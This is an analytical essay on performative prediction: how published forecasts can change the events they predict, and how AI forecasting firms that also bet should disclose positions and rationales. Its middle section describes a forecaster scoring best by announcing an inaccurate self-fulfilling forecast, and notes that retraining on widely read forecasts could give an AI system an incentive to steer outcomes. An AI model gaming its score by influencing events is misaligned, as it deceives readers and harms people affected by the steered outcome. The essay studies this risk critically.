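When a small change in a forecast can cause a sudden jump in the chance of the event, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In the example, the outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because the government does nothing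 and the outbreak happens, and any higher forecast is wrong because the government acts and prevents it.

This can happen even if the policy doesn't work perfectly. If the chance of an outbreak is 70% without distancing and 10% with it, any forecast up to 50% leads to a true chance of 70%, and any higher forecast leads to a true chance of 10%.

An accurate forecast is possible if the government responds gradually. Suppose it never acts on a forecast of 40%, always acts on one of 60%, and its chance of acting rises at a constant rate in between. If the forecast is 47.5%, the government has a 37.5% chance of acting. The risk of an outbreak is then 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.475, which matches the forecast.

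Finding an accurate number is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. More than one number can also be accurate, as with the company for which either of two credit ratings would have been correct. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow kind of data.

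### Why an accurate forecast may not score best

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended these ideas to machine learning. They define a model's performative risk as its average error on the outcomes that occur once people are using it:

Performative risk(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model, ℓ measures its error, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using it. For a single forecast p that receives a Brier score, this becomes:

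Performative risk(p) = g(p)(1 − p)² + [1 − g(p)]p²

A forecast is performatively stable if no other number would have scored better on the outcomes the forecast led to. With the Brier score, this means that p = g(p), so a stable forecast is accurate. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each number is scored on the outcomes it would lead to. The table compares the two for the candidates above.

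| | Outsider: g(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p | Favourite: g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p |
|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 25% | 40% |
| Its expected Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.2400 |
| Optimal forecast | 0% | 42.5% |
| True chance after the optimal forecast | 5% | 38.75% |
| Its expected Brier score | 0.0500 | 0.2388 |

For the favourite, the accurate forecast and the best-scoring forecast are almost the same. For the outsider, however, a forecaster would get the best score by announcing a 0% chance of winning. Donors would give up and the outsider's chance would fall to 5%, making the race much easier to predict. The 0% forecast would be inaccurate and would have ruined the campaign, but it would score much better than the accurate one.

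*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) also shows that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops methods for minimising performative risk directly. Minimising that risk makes sense for a bank trying to reduce defaults, but it would be a bad goal for an election forecaster, who could achieve it by discouraging any candidate whose chances are uncertain.

Repeatedly retraining a model on new outcomes, as many companies do, leads instead towards a stable point, where further retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions. If those conditions fail, the model may never stabilize. AI forecasting systems can also learn from past questions, such as those in BTF-3, where their forecasts could not have affected the outcomes. An incentive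 to steer outcomes would arise if a company trained its system on the results of forecasts that many people had read.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that accuracy in this sense is easier to achieve and less valuable than it sounds. The paper studied calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster who can choose between numbers at random can always make calibrated forecasts, even when the response has jumps. With the 70% and 10% outbreak risks, the forecaster could announce 50% about two thirds of the time and 51% otherwise. An outbreak would follow about half of all the announcements, and a test too coarse to separate 50% from 51% would not detect a problem.

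However, forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose campaign money follows forecasts so closely that a candidate's chance of winning becomes whatever the forecaster announces, so g(p) = p. A forecaster who gives 50% in every two-candidate race is then perfectly calibrated, since half of the candidates win, but the forecasts don't distinguish winners from losers. Their expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst possible in this case. Announcing 100% for one candidate in each race would be just as well calibrated and score a perfect 0, but the forecaster would then be deciding who wins. A good accuracy record therefore can't show whether a widely read forecaster predicted events or influenced them.

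### What publishing the reasons could change

The election experiments described here changed how people saw the forecast but never gave them reasons for it. The model of the outsider's campaign can still show how reasons might matter. In 0.05 + 0.8p, the 0.8 measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. It should rise if a rationale makes them trust the forecast more, and fall if the rationale shows that the forecast rests on one old poll.

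| Hypothetical effect of the rationale | Response | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes weak evidence | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| None (number published alone) | 0.8 | 25% |
| Makes the forecast slightly more persuasive | 0.84 | 31% |
| Makes it much more persuasive | 0.9 | 50% |

In the last case, p = 0.05 + 0.9p, so 0.1p = 0.05 and the accurate forecast doubles to 50%, although nothing about the candidate has changed. But if the forecaster first published 25% with the persuasive rationale, the candidate's true chance of winning would be 27.5%. It would approach 50% only as the forecaster kept updating the number and donors kept responding.

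The row with 0.84 is probably more realistic. In the hiring experiment, people who had their own information were about 5% more likely to agree with the AI when they saw brief reasoning. Increasing 0.8 by 5% gives 0.84. This is only a rough guide, since agreeing with an AI about a job candidate is very different from donating to a campaign.

A rationale can also change the 0.05, by showing people how they could help a candidate. Suppose donors read that the outsider is losing mainly because the campaign can't afford advertising in two cities, and a few of them pay for the advertisements. If this raises the 0.05 to 0.08, the accurate forecast rises from 25% to 40%. When people respond this strongly to forecasts, each percentage point of direct help eventually adds five points to the outsider's chance of winning.

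Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast can change the event, and whether that is good depends on the event. Few people would object if a rationale about a disease outbreak led a city to fix its water supply. But an AI company that gave one party's donors a list of the most useful places to spend money would be helping that party, even if it only meant to explain its forecast. In the weeks before an election, a company could reduce this risk by explaining both candidates' best opportunities in similar detail.

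### Forecasting each decision separately

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for decisions like the government's. The forecaster would publish two probabilities, a 70% chance of an outbreak without social distancing and a 10% chance with it. Both remain correct whatever the government decides after reading them. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for several levels of future emissions.

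This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the stated decision. If the 70% forecast also frightens people into staying at home before the government acts, the risk without official distancing will be lower than 70%. Elections are particularly difficult because a forecast can affect donations, volunteers, news coverage and turnout at once, and the forecaster would have to include all of these in the conditions.

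Nothing else may influence both the decision and the outcome, either. Otherwise the forecast can be correct and still mislead anyone who uses it to make the decision. Suppose a party is equally likely to have good or bad private polls in a state, and usually cancels its advertising there if they are bad:

| Private polls | Chance that the party cancels | Chance of winning with advertising | Chance of winning without it |
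|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| Bad | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Advertising adds only two percentage points to the party's chance of winning in either case. An outsider who can't see the polls should still forecast a 51% chance of winning if the party keeps advertising and 14% if it cancels, because cancelling is a sign of bad polls. Both forecasts are accurate, but a party official who took the 37-point difference between them as the effect of advertising would waste a lot of money.

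This is one of the best reasons to publish rationales. The forecasts could be 51% and 14% whether advertising wins elections or the party just advertises in the ones it expects to win. If the system also published a sentence such as "parties usually cancel when their private polls are bad", the official would know not to use the numbers as a guide to spending.

Scoring conditional forecasts creates another problem, because only the forecast for the chosen decision can be scored. Suppose distancing is so disruptive that the government will order it only if the risk without it is above 80%. If a forecaster believes that risk is 70% and says so, the government does nothing, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If the forecaster says 90% instead, the government orders distancing, so only the forecast of a 10% risk with distancing is scored, and its expected score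 is 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this. One of their solutions is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well the decision turns out for the person who made it.

AI systems still seemed relatively weak at conditional forecasts in late 2026, and their errors can be basic, as FutureSearch's conditioning mistake in the Bright Line Watch exercise shows. Newer models may be better, but testing them takes time because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. If each condition has a 20% chance of occurring, a tournament needs about 500 conditional questions to produce 100 scores.

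Until then, companies could make conditional forecasts safer by stating whether each one reflects what we would learn from a decision or what the decision would cause. In the example above, the party's chance of winning is 14% if we learn that it has cancelled its advertising. If it had been planning to advertise and cancels because of the forecast, its chance is about 49%.

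## Disclosure by AI forecasting companies that bet on their own predictions

A company that publishes an election forecast may also bet on the election. The bet gives the company a reason to be accurate, because mistakes cost it money. It also gives the company reasons to keep its best arguments secret, or to publish them when they will move the price in its favor.

Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal 2026) identifies the trader as Theo Summer, who later co-founded Preseen, and puts the total at about $1.9 million. Agarwal led Preseen's first funding round and has an interest in its reputation. If all the bets had been at fair odds, the chance of such a gain would have been at most 1 in 54,000. Preseen's strong tournament results make skill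 a more likely explanation than luck, although a popular market could produce one such winner by chance. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the gain because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

FutureSearch publishes much more about its trading, most of which is simulated. The table shows its results up to 10 or 11 August 2026.

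| Portfolio | Start date | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, simulated | 26 February 2026 | +49.8% |
| Kalshi, real money | 9 June 2026 | +5.9% |
| Polymarket, simulated | 24 April 2026 | −19.6% |
| S&P 500 shares, simulated | 5 August 2025 | +27.5% (index: +23.5%) |

Much of this record comes from one bet. In a simulated trade, FutureSearch paid 10 cents each for almost 30,000 contracts that would pay $1 if Chong Won-oh lost the Seoul mayoral election. It forecast an 87% chance that he would win. He lost, and the bet made $26,609. The settled bets in the two simulated prediction-market portfolios made a total of about $24,600, so without the Seoul bet they would have lost about $2,000. Paying 10 cents for a 13% chance of a dollar is a good bet, but winning one such bet is weak evidence of skill.

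In May, FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reported that the share portfolio had an annualised alpha of 21%, meaning the return left after allowing for its exposure to the whole market. By August, the alpha had fallen to 10.9%. The part of the return unrelated to the market varied by about 13 percentage points a year, so a portfolio chosen without skill would have an alpha at least that high about one year in five. The results leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against.

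Other AI traders have lost money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and they lost between 16.0% and 30.8% over 57 days early in the year. The models were older and had simple tools, but even an accurate forecaster will lose money to fees if its forecasts only match the market's.

Profits don't prove that a forecaster is accurate. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most AIs making money on Polymarket don't predict the future any better than other traders. They make it by offering to both buy and sell, by exploiting price differences, or by reacting first to news.

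### Why a trader would hide its reasons

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why research needs some secrecy. If prices always reflected everything anyone knew, nobody could profit from research, so people would stop paying for it and prices would no longer reflect its findings. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for the people who correct them to earn back what they spend on research.

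Suppose a forecast costs $8 and a trader can buy 100 contracts before the price moves. The forecast is worth its cost only if the trader expects to find an error of more than 8 cents per contract, so smaller errors can persist. If the forecast's cost falls to $1, errors of 2 cents become worth correcting.

Suppose a forecast shows that a contract selling for 40 cents is worth 60. A trader who buys 100 contracts before publishing it can expect to make $20, or $12 after paying $8 for the research. If the trader publishes first and everyone believes the forecast, the price immediately rises to 60 cents and the trader loses the $8 spent on research.

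Publishing the number alone would cause this loss if other traders trusted it. Explaining the forecast can also give away a longer-lasting advantage. Agarwal lists some of the unusual data Preseen collects, including procurement records and enrolments at international schools. If Preseen published how school enrolments had changed a forecast, competitors would learn how to use the same data on many other questions.

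Schwarz says that hedge funds are extremely secretive about their forecasting, and that FutureSearch keeps its own method of turning research into a forecast "under wraps". But FutureSearch publishes full rationales when customers make their forecasts public, so it evidently thinks the rationales don't reveal too much of the method. Withholding the reasons until a question resolves would protect a company's trades on that question, but not its advantage on similar ones.

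### Why a trader might publish after betting

Once a company has placed its bets, it can make more money by publishing its forecast and reasoning than by keeping them secret. Suppose it buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents, then publishes a forecast of 60% with a persuasive rationale. The price rises to 50 cents and the company sells, making $1,000. It keeps this profit even if the true chance was only 35%, in which case holding the contracts until the question resolved would have lost it $500 on average. Having money at stake therefore encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster can't sell to the people it has persuaded.

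A company could also mislead readers without publishing anything false. It might explain its predictions only on questions where it has finished buying, so readers would mostly see arguments that favoured the company's bets.

FutureSearch reduces this risk by listing its positions, including the losing ones, and its real trades are public on Kalshi. Most entries in the list show the company's probability and the market's, but no rationale. In one simulated trade, which lost $3,645, FutureSearch estimated an 88% chance of a ceasefire agreement between Russia and Ukraine by 30 June, when the market probability was 8%. A sentence of explanation could have helped readers judge whether the estimate was based on something traders had missed or on a misreading of the question.

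Explanations are especially useful for the trades that FutureSearch chooses. Schwarz says that once a week the company looks for busy, mostly geopolitical markets and picks those with the largest gaps between its forecast and the price. The market will be wrong in some of those cases, but this method also selects the questions on which FutureSearch's system has made its worst mistakes.

Readers should also know about conflicts that a list of trades doesn't reveal. Schwarz says he has confidentiality agreements with a few of the leading AI companies, and FutureSearch's positions include a bet on which company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026. The position cost less than $300 and there is no sign that it relied on confidential information, but a larger bet of this kind would deserve prominent disclosure. Companies that both trade and sell forecasts can also see their customers'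 questions. Knowing that a customer asked whether a particular merger will close could be valuable even before the system answers.

### When forecasts and prices copy each other

Forecasting systems often read market prices, and traders can use AI forecasts to decide what to buy. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that customers of the investing app Public can now have AI agents trade on events or use prediction-market data as a signal for their other investments. If a false rumour raises a contract's price from 40 to 50 cents, a system that reads the price might raise its forecast to 47%. Traders could then mistake the new forecast for independent evidence that the rumour is true.

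AI systems recently matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and its prompts include their prices or community probabilities. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters improved on these prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

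Dominus describes these entries as losing to the price they were given, but the benchmark compares them with the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days after the price forecasters see. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so a forecaster could improve on the price it saw and still count as worse. In a rougher but fairer comparison with the earlier price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

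The count of 442 is also a poor guide to today's best systems, because the entries come from 33 rounds of forecasting and include older models. Dominus doesn't say whether the test excluded runs in which the model never saw a price. The two strongest entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, beat even the later price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Neither result remains significant after the correction for 527 tests, but testing these two separately is reasonable because both were already central to a public argument about the benchmark.

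ForecastBench's own runs are a better test of what models add, because they gave models the same questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models therefore got most of their accuracy from the market price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

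Forecasters can come close to the market price without copying it. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree. A rationale can help readers tell whether a forecaster copied the price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Anyone who already knew the price would learn little from that forecast, whereas a rationale that cited an overlooked court filing would give them a reason to update.

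However, a model's stated reasoning often omits the influence of an earlier forecast, so hiding the market price from the system is safer. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) blocked known prediction-market sites while AI agents researched their forecasts. The leading agents still matched Polymarket's accuracy on 54 questions. The sample is small, and some news articles may have quoted the odds, but the result suggests that good systems don't need to copy the market.

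A forecast made without seeing the market price can be useful even if the market is more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that on busy markets, a blend that gave its AI system about a third of the weight beat both the system and the market. If the market gives 60% and the AI gives 30%, that blend is 50%. But if the AI reads the price and publishes 50% itself, a reader who applies the same blend will get 57%, because the market's opinion is counted twice. Companies should therefore publish both the final probability and the one their system gave before it saw any prices. A written rationale can warn readers about double counting, but they need the earlier probability to correct for it.

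### What the law requires

Financial regulators already have rules for people who publish opinions about investments they own. Article 20 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or distributes investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively and to disclose conflicts of interest. Delegated Regulation 2016/958 requires authors to separate facts from opinions, label forecasts and state the important assumptions behind them. Professional analysts must also summarise their valuation method and say if they hold a net position above 0.5% of the shares of a company they cover.

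These rules could cover some of FutureSearch's stock forecasts, because an opinion about a company's value can count as an investment recommendation. In August 2025, for example, FutureSearch valued the chemicals company Albemarle at $61.9 billion, when its market value was $7.9 billion. The regulation can apply to publishers outside the EU if the shares trade on a European venue. It also treats it as market manipulation to take a position in an investment, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the resulting price movement without properly disclosing the conflict of interest.

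Most forecasts of world events fall outside these rules, because the regulation covers financial instruments that trade on EU venues and instruments whose value depends on them. A Polymarket contract on an election is usually neither, though a contract on a listed company's share price might qualify.

American law also focuses on securities. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court considered the case of an investment newsletter publisher that had bought shares shortly before recommending them, then sold them after the price rose. The Court held that investment advisers must disclose this practice, and that the regulator did not have to prove that they intended to harm clients. Advisers who trade this way may, perhaps without realising it, choose shares based on how they expect readers to react instead of how they expect the company to perform.

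However, an AI company that publishes the same forecasts for everyone might not count as an adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Court ruled that the law exempts genuine publications that appear regularly and don't give personal advice. A company that tailors investment forecasts to individual customers would have a weaker claim to that exemption.

The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification comes closest to requiring that published reasons be the actual ones. When a broker publishes research on a security, the analyst must certify that the research accurately reflects their personal views and disclose whether their pay depended on those views. The rule defines an analyst as a natural person, so an AI system can't sign the certificate. A forecasting company could instead certify that nobody edited the rationale to support a trade.

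These securities rules would not normally apply to a forecast about an election contract on Kalshi, because American regulators treat such contracts as derivatives. Commodities law prohibits fraud and manipulation in these markets, so lying to raise the price of a contract could be illegal. Companies that sell trading advice may also have to register with the derivatives regulator, but the law imposes no general duty to explain a forecast.

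Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them credit. Whoever made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A forecast that a country will enter a recession isn't a decision about any particular person, so it doesn't create this right. Article 50 generally requires publishers to label AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A company can meet that requirement without giving any reasons for its forecast.

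For now, readers of most event forecasts have to rely on voluntary disclosure. A company that trades could state its position beside each forecast and promise not to trade on the question for a fixed period after publication, such as a week. It should give the position as a share of all open contracts in that market, because a $5,000 bet would barely affect the price in a market on control of Congress but could move it in one on an obscure local election.
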